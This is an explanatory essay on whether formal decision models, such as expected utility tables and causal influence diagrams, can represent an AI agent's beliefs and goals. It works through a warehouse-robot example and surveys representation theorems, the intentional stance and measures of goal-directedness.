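# Whether a formal decision model can represent an AI agent's reasoning and goals

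## What a decision model contains, and what it is asked to represent

A formal decision model lists the options open to an agent, the states the world might be in, and the outcome of each option in each state. It also includes a probability for each state, a utility for each outcome, which is a number that expresses how the agent ranks it, and a rule for picking an option. Economists use such models to explain why people buy insurance, philosophers to say what makes a choice rational, and AI researchers to design systems and analyse how trained systems behave. *Decision Theory*, Thoma's survey of the field, traces the idea that a gambler maximises an expected value to letters between Pascal and Fermat in 1654. The table of options against states became the standard format after Leonard Savage's work of 1954.

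When people describe an AI system as an agent, they say that it has goals, believes things about its surroundings, reasons about what to do and acts on the result. A decision model can easily represent some of that description but very little of the rest. How much it can represent depends on what the model contains and on what "represent" means. A small example can explain both.

### One choice in three notations

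A warehouse robot has to carry a crate to the packing station by one of two corridors. The short one takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 30 if it is blocked, and the chance of a blockage is 20%. The long one always takes 15. The robot cannot tell from the junction whether the short corridor is clear. Its utility is minus the trip time in minutes, so a faster trip scores higher.

| | Short corridor clear (probability 0.8) | Short corridor blocked (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
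|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short corridor | −10 | −30 | −14 |
| Take the long corridor | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The rows are the options and the two middle columns are the states, which lie outside the robot's control. Each cell where they cross holds an outcome, written here as its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists the usual conditions on such a table: exactly one state obtains, the agent performs exactly one act, and no state rules out any act. The robot must therefore be able to take either corridor whether or not there is a blockage.

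The last column holds the expected utility of each option, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Here *a* is an option, *s* runs over the states, P(s) is the probability of a state and u(a, s) is the utility of taking *a* in that state. For the short corridor the sum is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−30) = −8 − 6 = −14. The long corridor has a utility of −15 in both states, so its expected utility is also −15. The robot chooses an option with the highest expected utility, so it takes the short corridor. At a blockage rate of 25% it would be indifferent between the two, and above that rate it would take the long corridor.

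The utilities must represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is preferred. Suppose the engineers had used minus the square of the minutes. The ranking of the outcomes would stay the same, with 10 minutes best and 30 minutes worst, but the short corridor would now score −260 against −225 for the long one. The robot would change its route because squaring penalises long delays more heavily. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never alters the choice. Counting in seconds, for example, gives −840 and −900, and the robot still takes the short corridor. "Deliver quickly" is therefore too vague to serve as a utility function until someone decides how much worse a 30-minute trip is than a 15-minute one.

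The same choice can be written as a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation it may observe. The robot at the junction observes nothing relevant, so its best policy is always to take the short route. If a reliable sensor at the junction shows whether the corridor is blocked, the policy must cover two cases, and there are four possible policies without randomness. Always taking the short route still scores −14, and always taking the long route scores −15. Taking the short route when the corridor is clear and the long route when it is blocked scores −11, and doing the reverse scores −18. The sensor therefore saves three minutes a trip on average.

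A third notation is the causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes stand for decisions and some for utilities. In the diagram below, round brackets mark chance nodes, square brackets mark the decision, and angle brackets mark the utility.

```
( Blockage )  ──┐
                ├──>  ( Minutes )  ──>  < Utility >
[ Route ]     ──┘
```

Published diagrams usually use circles, squares and diamonds for these, following the conventions in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A solid arrow stands for causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an "information link", stands for something the agent knows when it chooses. No arrow connects Blockage and Route, because the robot does not know the state of the corridor when it chooses and its choice does not affect that state. The sensor would add a dotted arrow from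 Blockage to Route. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an observation material if removing its link lowers the best expected utility the agent can reach. The sensor reading is material, because without it the best score falls from −11 to −14.

In the formal version of the diagram, every node except the decision has a function that determines its value from its causes and chance. Minutes is 10, 30 or 15 depending on Route and Blockage, and Utility is minus Minutes. The decision node has no function until the agent selects a policy, which then becomes its function. The result is an ordinary causal model with no special node for an agent.

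### Causal and evidential decision theory

The formula above gives each state the same probability whichever option the agent takes. But a state's probability sometimes depends on the option, and two theories differ on which kind of dependence should count.

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should value an option by what it would cause. David Lewis's version, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, puts the causal information in the states. Each state is a "dependency hypothesis" K, a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does now, and the value of an option is EU(a) = Σₖ P(K) · u(a, K). The robot's problem has two such hypotheses. On the first, the short corridor would take 10 minutes and the long one 15; on the second, they would take 30 and 15. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the options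 score −14 and −15 as before. On a causal graph, the corresponding operation is an intervention. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes this as cutting every arrow into the decision node, setting the node to the option being evaluated, and working out the effects downstream.

Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should value an option by how good the outcome probably is, given that the agent takes it. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory, used the probability of each state conditional on the option: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s), where P(s | a) is P(s and a) divided by P(a). He called the result the option's "news value", or how much the agent would welcome the news that it takes the option. The division requires P(a) to be above zero, so the robot must give some probability to taking each corridor. Its choice is no evidence about the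 blockage, so P(blocked | short) is 0.2, and the options again score −14 and −15.

The two theories can also agree when choice and state are connected. Suppose a robot's wide trolley tends to knock boxes off the shelves, so that taking the short corridor raises the chance of a blockage there to 30%. Both calculations use that 30%, the causal one because the robot would cause the extra blockages and the evidential one because taking the corridor is a sign of them. Both give the short corridor a value of −16, so the robot takes the long way. Huttegger (2023) notes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the theories agree as long as the evidence for good outcomes follows the causal relationships.

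### Where the agent appears in the model

Intentional agency is the capacity to act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) makes it the first of three conditions for free will, along with alternative possibilities and causal control. List defines beliefs as states that represent what things are like, and desires as states that represent something to bring about, or that rank such outcomes or assign utility to them.

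A third component is that the agent acts *because of* what it believes and wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats the causal theory of action as the standard account. On this theory, something is an intentional action if mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view cause it in the right way. Suppose a robot stores the information that the short corridor is usually clear and has early delivery as its target, but veers into that corridor because a wheel has jammed. On this theory, the robot has not acted intentionally, because its belief and goal did not cause the movement. Many philosophers of action now also hold that intentions are a further kind of state, which no combination of beliefs and desires can replace.

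The corridor table represents part of this well. Its probabilities look like beliefs and its utilities like desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a theory of such attitudes and how they cohere as much as a theory of choice. The table represents reasoning much less well. Once the numbers are in place, reasoning appears only as the instruction to calculate the sums and take the maximum. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the simplest model of this kind as "arg max", an operation that takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. Nothing in that operation corresponds to noticing a consideration, doubting an estimate or looking for another way through the building.

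Huttegger makes the same point about standard theories of rational choice. Apart from the calculation, deliberation enters them only in setting up the decision problem, which happens before anyone applies the theory. For the robot, somebody had to realise that blockages mattered, estimate their frequency at 20%, and decide that the two corridors were the only options. An engineer may have done all of this. A more capable robot might do some of it itself, but the finished table would look the same in either case.

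Its goals also enter the model as given, in the figures −10, −30 and −15. The table contains no reason for counting minutes rather than battery charge or the safety of the people in the corridor. Expected utility theory leaves out such reasons by design. Thoma explains that it places no requirement on the content of an agent's ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. Whether the omission matters depends on what the model is used for.

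### Three things "representing an agent" can mean

The least demanding job is to predict behaviour. A model succeeds at this if its forecasts are right across the range of situations that matter, including situations not used to build it. For example, the corridor model predicts that the robot will switch to the long route if the blockage rate rises to 30%, and observers can check this without examining the robot's internals. A machine that stored only the rule "go short if the blockage rate is below 25%" would switch at the same point without containing a utility or calculating a sum. A decision model of that machine would be an as-if representation, meaning that it fits the behaviour without implying that its parts exist inside the agent. Its utilities can be what Thoma calls "constructivist", a convenient summary of preferences rather than a psychological quantity.

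AI analysts often use influence diagrams to predict behaviour. The diagrams were first used to help people make decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has optimised it for an objective. Their results concern optimal policies, so predictions about a real system also depend on whether training has brought it close enough to the optimum. A footnote in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) links the diagrams to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The footnote links ordinary causal graphs to his physical stance, which doesn't involve beliefs or desires.

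A decision model can also describe states inside the agent. For this, something in the agent's machinery must encode the probability, something must encode the ranking of outcomes, and the agent's behaviour must depend on both. In a simple robot, an engineer can test the probability directly by overwriting the stored 0.2 with 0.3 and leaving the corridor unchanged. If the robot then goes the long way, the stored number has the effect on behaviour that a belief has in the model. This test is much harder to run on a trained system, because nobody wrote the number in a known place and there may be no single number to find.

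The states must also be stable enough to count as the agent's beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that language models often lack this stability. Their apparent beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals, and the models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If rewording the delivery request moved a system's estimate of a blockage from 20% to 60%, no single table would describe the system's beliefs.

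How much representing an agent's reasoning differs from predicting its behaviour depends on what a belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which represents an AI's subjective beliefs as a causal influence diagram, contrasts two families of theory. Representationalists look for the internal representations that make up a belief, while dispositionalists define belief by its correspondence to behaviour. For a dispositionalist, a model that correctly predicted the robot's behaviour in every possible situation would leave little more to discover about its beliefs. A representationalist would still want to examine the internals of the machine with the single stored line.

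The third job of a decision model is to guide the agent's own decisions. The robot must then have the table, or something equivalent, and must be able to read off its own probabilities and utilities and finish the calculation before the crate is due. Thoma distinguishes using decision theory to guide actions from using it to judge them. An agent can do what the theory counts as rational without consulting it, and agents who are bad at calculating expected utilities may do better with simple rules of thumb.

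An agent that uses the model also has to work out what would happen if it took the options it will reject. This is easy for the robot, because its two-row table covers corridors and minutes and leaves out the robot's own workings. Demski and Garrabrant compare this position to that of a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and can hold all of it in mind. An embedded agent is smaller than the world it models and is part of it, so its own future action is one of the facts it is trying to describe.

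A model can do one of these jobs and fail at another. The corridor table predicts the behavior of the machine with the single stored line but fits it in no other respect. Another robot might consult the table on every trip but also have a safety override that stops it whenever a person steps into its path. The table would then guide the robot's decisions but, on a busy day, poorly predict where it ends up.

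### The objections

Some critics hold that no decision model, however well built, can represent an agent's reasoning and goals. Their arguments rely on two further terms. Determinism is the thesis that a system's complete state at one time, together with its laws, fixes every later state. A deductive system is a set of axioms and inference rules, together with everything that can be proved from them. If the axioms include the corridor figures and the rules of arithmetic, "the short corridor scores −14" is one of the system's theorems.

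- **Determinism:** if the robot's program and circumstances already fix which corridor it will take, only one row of the table was ever open to it, and a model with two options describes a choice that does not exist.
- **Self-grounding:** a formal system can neither give its own symbols meaning nor be the source of its own goals, so whatever the numbers in the table are about, and whatever they are for, comes from the people who built the robot.
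- **Closedness:** a decision model is a closed model, with its options, states and vocabulary all fixed before the reasoning starts, whereas a real agent can come across things for which it had no term and think of options that were not on its list.

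## Whether a model that fits behaviour shows that a system has goals and beliefs

An observer who watches the warehouse robot for a month notices that it takes the short corridor whenever the blockage rate is below 25% and the long one whenever the rate is higher. The decision model that counts minutes predicts every trip. The observer concludes that the robot wants to save time and has beliefs about blockages. That conclusion relies on four premises:

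1. The robot chooses as a decision model with certain probabilities and utilities would recommend.
2. A system without goals or beliefs would probably not fit a decision model.
3. No model with very different probabilities and utilities fits the robot equally well.
4. When a model fits in this way, its probabilities and utilities describe beliefs and goals that the system has.

### What representation theorems prove

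A representation theorem sets out when an agent fits a decision model. It starts from the agent's preferences and proves that, if they meet certain conditions, the agent ranks its options as an expected utility maximiser would. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1944. It concerns preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as an 80% chance of a 10-minute trip and a 20% chance of a 30-minute one. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives four conditions, or axioms:

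- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or being indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between them.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that offers A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

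Continuity lets an observer assign a utility to each outcome. The observer gives the 10-minute trip a utility of 1 and the 30-minute trip a utility of 0, then offers the robot a choice between a certain 15-minute trip and a gamble between the other two, varying the odds. A robot that minimises expected travel time is indifferent when the gamble has a 75% chance of the 10-minute trip, so the 15-minute trip gets a utility of 0.75. If the robot instead minimises the expected square of travel time, it is indifferent at about 84%, and the 15-minute trip gets 0.84. The other axioms guarantee that utilities found this way reproduce the rest of the agent's preferences.

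Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His theorem concerns acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If the robot would rather stake a prize on the corridor being clear than on a draw with a 75% chance of winning, it gives "clear" a probability above 0.75. With enough such comparisons, an observer can work out both a probability function and a utility function.

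Neither theorem describes how the agent works internally. Bales considers only the claim that an AI system acts as if it maximised expected utility, which is enough to predict its behaviour. He treats a preference as just a disposition to choose. On that reading, the theorems compactly summarise a long list of dispositions, and the summary would be the same for the machine with the single stored rule.

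The theorems also assume that the observer already knows the agent's preferences. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) starts from behaviour because an observer can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only if the observer knows its beliefs, and vice versa. Suppose a robot takes the long corridor when the true blockage rate is 20%. It may be minimising expected minutes but wrongly believe the rate is 30%, or it may have the rate right and be minimising expected squared minutes. One choice cannot distinguish these explanations. Savage's method can distinguish them, but it needs a ranking of all the acts, including those the agent will never take. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy specifies only the most preferred action, and that most current AI systems do not satisfy Savage's axioms.

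Some AI researchers expect more capable systems to satisfy such axioms. Steve Omohundro suggested, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, the argument that an agent that violates the axioms would accept a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. According to this argument, developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, so it will avoid such losses and behave as if it maximised expected utility. Bales rejects this argument. He notes that nobody has found a sure-loss argument for the continuity axiom, and that full protection against such trades may not be worth the effort. Company boards face harsh competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. He thinks competitive pressure may push AI systems towards maximising expected utility without necessarily bringing them close to it.

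### Any behaviour fits some model

Bales also argues that the conclusion would be uninformative even if it were true, because every possible pattern of behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Take any policy π that gives one action for each situation h, and define

u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

Whatever π does has an expected utility of 1 and every alternative has 0, so the system maximises expected utility by doing what it would have done anyway.

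For the corridor robot, this function gives 1 to the short corridor when blockages are rare and 1 to the long corridor when they are common, without counting minutes. Another robot has a loose wire that makes it alternate between the corridors regardless of blockages. It gets 1 for taking the short corridor on odd-numbered trips and the long one on even-numbered trips, so it maximises expected utility just as well as the first.

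A stone on the warehouse floor can be modelled in the same way. Its options are staying put, with a utility of 1, and rolling to the packing station, with a utility of 0. In this model, the stone always chooses the best option. It cannot roll to the packing station by itself, but the construction does not require that a system be able to take the options listed for it.

The construction also gives the observer no reason to attribute one belief rather than another. The chosen action is worth 1 in every state, so its expected utility is 1 whatever probabilities the system assigns to the states.

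A formal decision model can fit even behaviour that looks irrational. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again, three pence poorer, and its preferences seem to violate transitivity. But its utilities may depend on the time. If it most wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, each swap can be worth a penny.

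McGregor and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They model a system as a process that receives sensor values and produces actions, possibly at random. They then look for an environment in which that behaviour gives the system the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The environment includes a success signal that the system cannot observe. This single environment represents both the goal and the beliefs about its surroundings that an observer attributes to the system.

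Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good. For a deterministic system, an observer can always make the actual behaviour the only optimal one by attributing to the system the belief that any deviation would make success impossible. Random behaviour can never be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do just as well. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the hope of recognising agents by special features of their behaviour. The stone has no goals or beliefs, yet a model can fit it as well as it fits anything else, so the second premise is false unless something limits the models an observer may use.

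The third premise also fails without such limits. In Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in their zero point and unit, but McGregor and colleagues' interpretations of one system can be very different from each other. In a version of one of their examples, a robot must make a second attempt at a delivery. There is a 90% chance that its first attempt worked and it is in room X, where pressing button A would bring another success. Otherwise, the first attempt failed and it is in room Y, where it needs to press button B. The robot can't tell which room it is in. If it wants to succeed at least once, it should press B, because its choice matters only if the first attempt failed. An observer can explain this behaviour by saying that the robot is certain it is in room Y, or that it thinks it is probably in room X and places no value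 on a second success.

### Limiting the utilities

The usual reply is that only some utility functions should count. Bales agrees that the claim becomes informative once the utilities are constrained, but adds that the probabilities need constraints too. One possible constraint is simplicity, since simple utility functions are easier to compute with and successful agents may tend to have them. Another could come from knowledge of how developers build and train the system.

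Simplicity helps with the corridor robot. Suppose the warehouse opens a third corridor that always takes 12 minutes. A model based on travel time predicts that the robot will switch from the short corridor to the new one when the blockage rate passes 10%. The trivial utility function predicts nothing until someone has seen the robot choose. The claim that the robot wants to save time can therefore be tested, and a correct prediction is some evidence for it.

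The stone is a harder case for this reply. "Staying put is worth 1" is at least as simple as "save minutes", and it also makes correct predictions. The better reason to deny that the stone has a goal is that gravity and friction explain why it stays put. Similarly, the loose wire explains why the robot alternates, without assuming that it desires variety. An observer therefore has to compare the decision model with explanations that don't involve goals, as well as with other decision models.

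Knowing how the system was built can help with this comparison. If engineers wrote a time target into the robot's program, the observer has a reason to attribute that goal to the robot that does not depend on the model's fit. But, as Bales says, the model then no longer gives predictions from minimal assumptions. He considers the possibility that knowing a system's goals would then be more useful than the expected utility model itself, and recommends using several kinds of model together.

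### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance makes successful prediction the test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on knowing how a system is supposed to work. *Collected Papers, Volume 1* (Stich, 2011) includes Dennett's example of a chess-playing computer. A human opponent may find the program too complex to trace, but can still predict the computer's next move by working out what a good move would be given its information. This assumes that the program is both rational and free from faults.

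Dennett calls anything that people can successfully treat in this way an intentional system. According to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a set of course notes, the test is whether the stance predicts the system's behaviour successfully and "most efficiently". Good chess computers pass this test. On this account, there is no further question of whether the system "really" has beliefs.

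*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains a thermostat's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. On this explanation, the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. This predicts the behaviour correctly, but so does the shorter statement "the switch closes below 65 degrees", and the switch already accounts for what all the cases have in common. Bennett contrasts the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many different ways in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiological description is unlikely to identify anything that sets all these movements apart from the animal's other movements, whereas "it is looking for food" does.

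List accepts the method but rejects the definition of an agent as anything that can be predicted as one, which seems to make agency depend largely on the observer. He treats agency as a real property of a system, and the success of intentional explanations as evidence for it. He compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not itself the ability to drive. Physicists likewise treat the success of explanations in terms of gravity as evidence that gravity exists. This gives the fourth premise a more modest form, in which a good fit supports the claim that the system has goals and beliefs but can be misleading.

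List also requires the intentional explanation to be clearly better than its rivals before he will treat a system as a free, choosing agent. He denies this status to the thermostat and a simple chess computer. The chess computer considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best on an objective function, so a decision model describes it naturally. But List says it can be described equally well as a deterministic system with a rule that takes each board position to the next. This second description contains no options or goals, and he sees no need to attribute richer capacities to the computer than this description requires.

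This argument works better for the thermostat than for the chess computer. The thermostat's rule fits in one line without mentioning a goal. Listing the next move for every chess position is impossible in practice, and the short way to state the rule, "play the move with the highest score", relies on the objective function again. List acknowledges in a footnote that one might argue such a description has not really eliminated the element of choice. He also allows that intentional explanation may be warranted when an AI system is too complex for any other kind of explanation to be practical.

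McGregor and colleagues' formalism treats the two machines alike. If both are deterministic, each has an interpretation under which its behaviour is uniquely optimal, and so does the stone. They study "as-if" agency and take no position on whether a thermostat lacks something that a true agent needs. They acknowledge that their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and they suspect that what is missing has to do with limits on memory and other resources. The framework also cannot distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both are true in the same circumstances, but a person might take longer to reach the second or make a mistake on the way.

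The intentional stance is also limited when the system is a large trained network, because the observer is often trying to find out what the system's goal is. A chess player can use the stance against a computer because everyone knows that the computer is trying to win. Suppose a robot has learned to navigate in a building where the fastest route is always the best lit. An observer could predict its behaviour equally well by assuming that it wants to save time or that it wants to stay in the light, until the robot reaches a building where the fastest route is dark.

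### What competence at many goals reveals

Richens and colleagues give a stronger argument for inferring something like belief from behaviour. They prove that if a system is competent at many different goals, which a stone cannot be, its policy must contain an approximate model of how its environment works.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses one of at least two actions, and each action leads to a given next state with a fixed probability P. The agent observes the state fully and can eventually get from any state to any other. It receives goals as instructions, such as "reach the packing station, then return to the charger", and its policy gives an action for each combination of goal and history. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as repairing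 a machine or finding an engineer.

The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least 90% of the best achievable chance. The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

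If the true probability is 0.2 and the failure rate is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of depth 11 gives an estimate within about 0.19 of the truth, which is too imprecise to be very useful. The estimate is within 0.06 at depth 101 and within 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives an estimate within 0.06 if it maintains that rate at depth 1,001.

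The proof uses either-or goals, in which the agent's action shows which of two incompatible sub-goals it is more likely to achieve. Suppose the robot has a 20% chance of finding a blockage each time it enters the short corridor. Its task is to make 100 trips and meet one of two targets, "at most k blockages" or "more than k blockages", and its first move commits it to a target. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 5 and "at most k" when k is 40. Its choice should switch near k = 20, so an observer can infer a probability of about 0.2 without looking inside the robot.

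Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about its failure rate. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agent became able to handle deeper goals.

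The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal about the next state even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to the thermostat or the chess computer, because neither accepts long sequences of new goals, although turning the thermostat's dial does change its target. The chess computer may well contain a model of the game, but an observer would have to examine its program to find out.

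The theorem supports attributing beliefs much more than attributing goals, because it takes the goals as given. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the environment. Richens and colleagues derive the environment from the policy and the goal. A warehouse robot that can carry out a thousand different instructions must have learned a lot about the warehouse, but its competence does not show which of the thousand outcomes, if any, it would pursue without instructions. Identifying a goal from behaviour takes other evidence. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments.

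Even the support for beliefs has limits. An agent may know little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error permitted at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is almost five times that probability. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. This may be enough for a dispositionalist to say that the agent has beliefs, but not for a representationalist.

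### Whether language models have beliefs

Language models do not meet the theorem's assumptions in ordinary use, because a conversation about the world is not a fully observed environment with a finite set of states. Any argument for attributing beliefs to them therefore needs a basis other than the theorem. Besides the instability of their apparent beliefs, List reports the objection that a language model may be a "stochastic parrot", which produces text that statistically fits its input but has no states that work as beliefs.

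The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, whom List quotes, reply that beliefs might be very helpful for predicting text. Training rewards a model for accurate predictions rather than for tracking truth, but states that represent the world could arise as a by-product. They compare this with people who play board games, invest money or work out how to get from Prague to Toronto. Such tasks lead people to form accurate beliefs because these beliefs help them to act well. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

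Some evidence comes from inside the models. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found representations of space and time in language models that held up when the prompts varied, and individual neurons that reliably encoded coordinates. They concluded cautiously that the models had "basic ingredients of a world model". Richens and colleagues use "world model" more strictly, to mean a model that predicts what follows from each action. A system could represent where Prague and Toronto are without representing what would happen if someone took a particular flight.

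Levinstein and Herrmann's argument gives much less support to attributing goals than to attributing beliefs. An accurate map is useful for almost any task, which is a reason to expect one in many kinds of capable system. Finding one in a language model would therefore reveal very little about what the model was trying to do with it.

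## How goal-directedness is defined and measured

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of a stated goal explains a system's behaviour. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so a useful measure has to do more than find one. Researchers have compared goal-based explanations with ones that involve no goals, changed the effects of a system's actions to see whether it adapts, and calculated how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour.

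### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent from a record of its inputs and outputs. A "device" description gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" description gives a utility function and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for it. An observer who starts with equal odds on the two kinds of description can then apply Bayes' rule:

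P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the recorded actions, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is the same average for the device descriptions.

Suppose the corridor robot has its sensor and makes ten trips, and the short corridor is clear on eight of them. The robot takes the faster corridor every time. If saving time is the only goal the observer considers, and every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance, the agent description gives this record a probability of 1/11. The device description uses a separate, unknown chance of taking the short corridor for each sensor reading, and gives the record a probability of 1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27. If the two descriptions are equally likely in advance, the probability that the robot is an agent is 27/38, or 71%. After 100 trips in the same proportions, it is 94%. The agent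 description gives the record a higher probability because it uses one error rate for both readings, while the device description needs a separate number for each.

A robot that ignored the sensor and took the short corridor on all ten trips would have only a 5% chance of being an agent. But if the observer also considers the goal of being in the short corridor and gives it the same weight as saving time, the probability rises to 56%.

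Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions treated the triangle as reacting to the square in front of it and its last move, while the agent descriptions treated it as trying to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made its moves hundreds of millions of times more probable than the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its moves about 900 times more probable than the device descriptions did. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it set off for one balloon and then turned towards another, it counted as an agent only if the agent descriptions allowed its goal to change.

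The method can classify a system as an agent even if it only reacts to its inputs. Orseau and colleagues cite AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead. The network's rule is a huge list of weights, whereas the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

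### Changing the effects of actions

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this comparison is based only on what a system actually does, so it may count a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. They instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

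To test for this, they give each variable in a causal graph a "mechanism", a second variable that sets how the first depends on its causes. For the robot, the mechanism for Blockage is the blockage rate, the mechanism for Minutes is how long each corridor takes, and the mechanism for Route is the robot's policy. Experimenters change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and record whether the policy changes. The robot must be able to find out about the change, for example by making many trips. The output diagram marks which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

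A variable that influences the policy counts as a utility only if that influence remains when the variable no longer affects anything further along the graph, which rules out instrumental goals. The influence must also disappear when the system's action no longer affects anything, which rules out purely mechanical responses.

This second requirement separates the time-saving robot from the machine with the single stored rule, although both change corridors when the blockage rate passes 25%. If the experimenters make every trip take 15 minutes, regardless of route or blockages, the time-saving robot no longer has a reason to respond to the blockage rate. The other machine still switches at 25%, so it isn't an agent on this definition.

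A thermostat also fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process of a typical reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces. A language model could perhaps pass without retraining if its prompt described a change and it acted differently in response.

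Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. The agents must respond optimally to every change and always break ties in the same way, and the experimenters must be able to set any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes. The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether a system contains an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues add that this answer can depend on how the modeller writes the model, because the same causal structure contains an agent only if some variables are labelled as mechanisms.

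### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behavior by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random. The inputs are a causal influence diagram, the system's policy and the utility function.

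The calculation has to allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it with the most randomness, or entropy, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

P_β(a) = exp(β · EU(a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β · EU(a′)).

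The number β represents competence. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. The score uses whichever β predicts the system's actual policy π best:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ log P_β(a) − log(1/n) ].

Here n is the number of options, and E_π is the average over the actions the system actually takes. For several decisions, the score is the sum of the terms for each decision.

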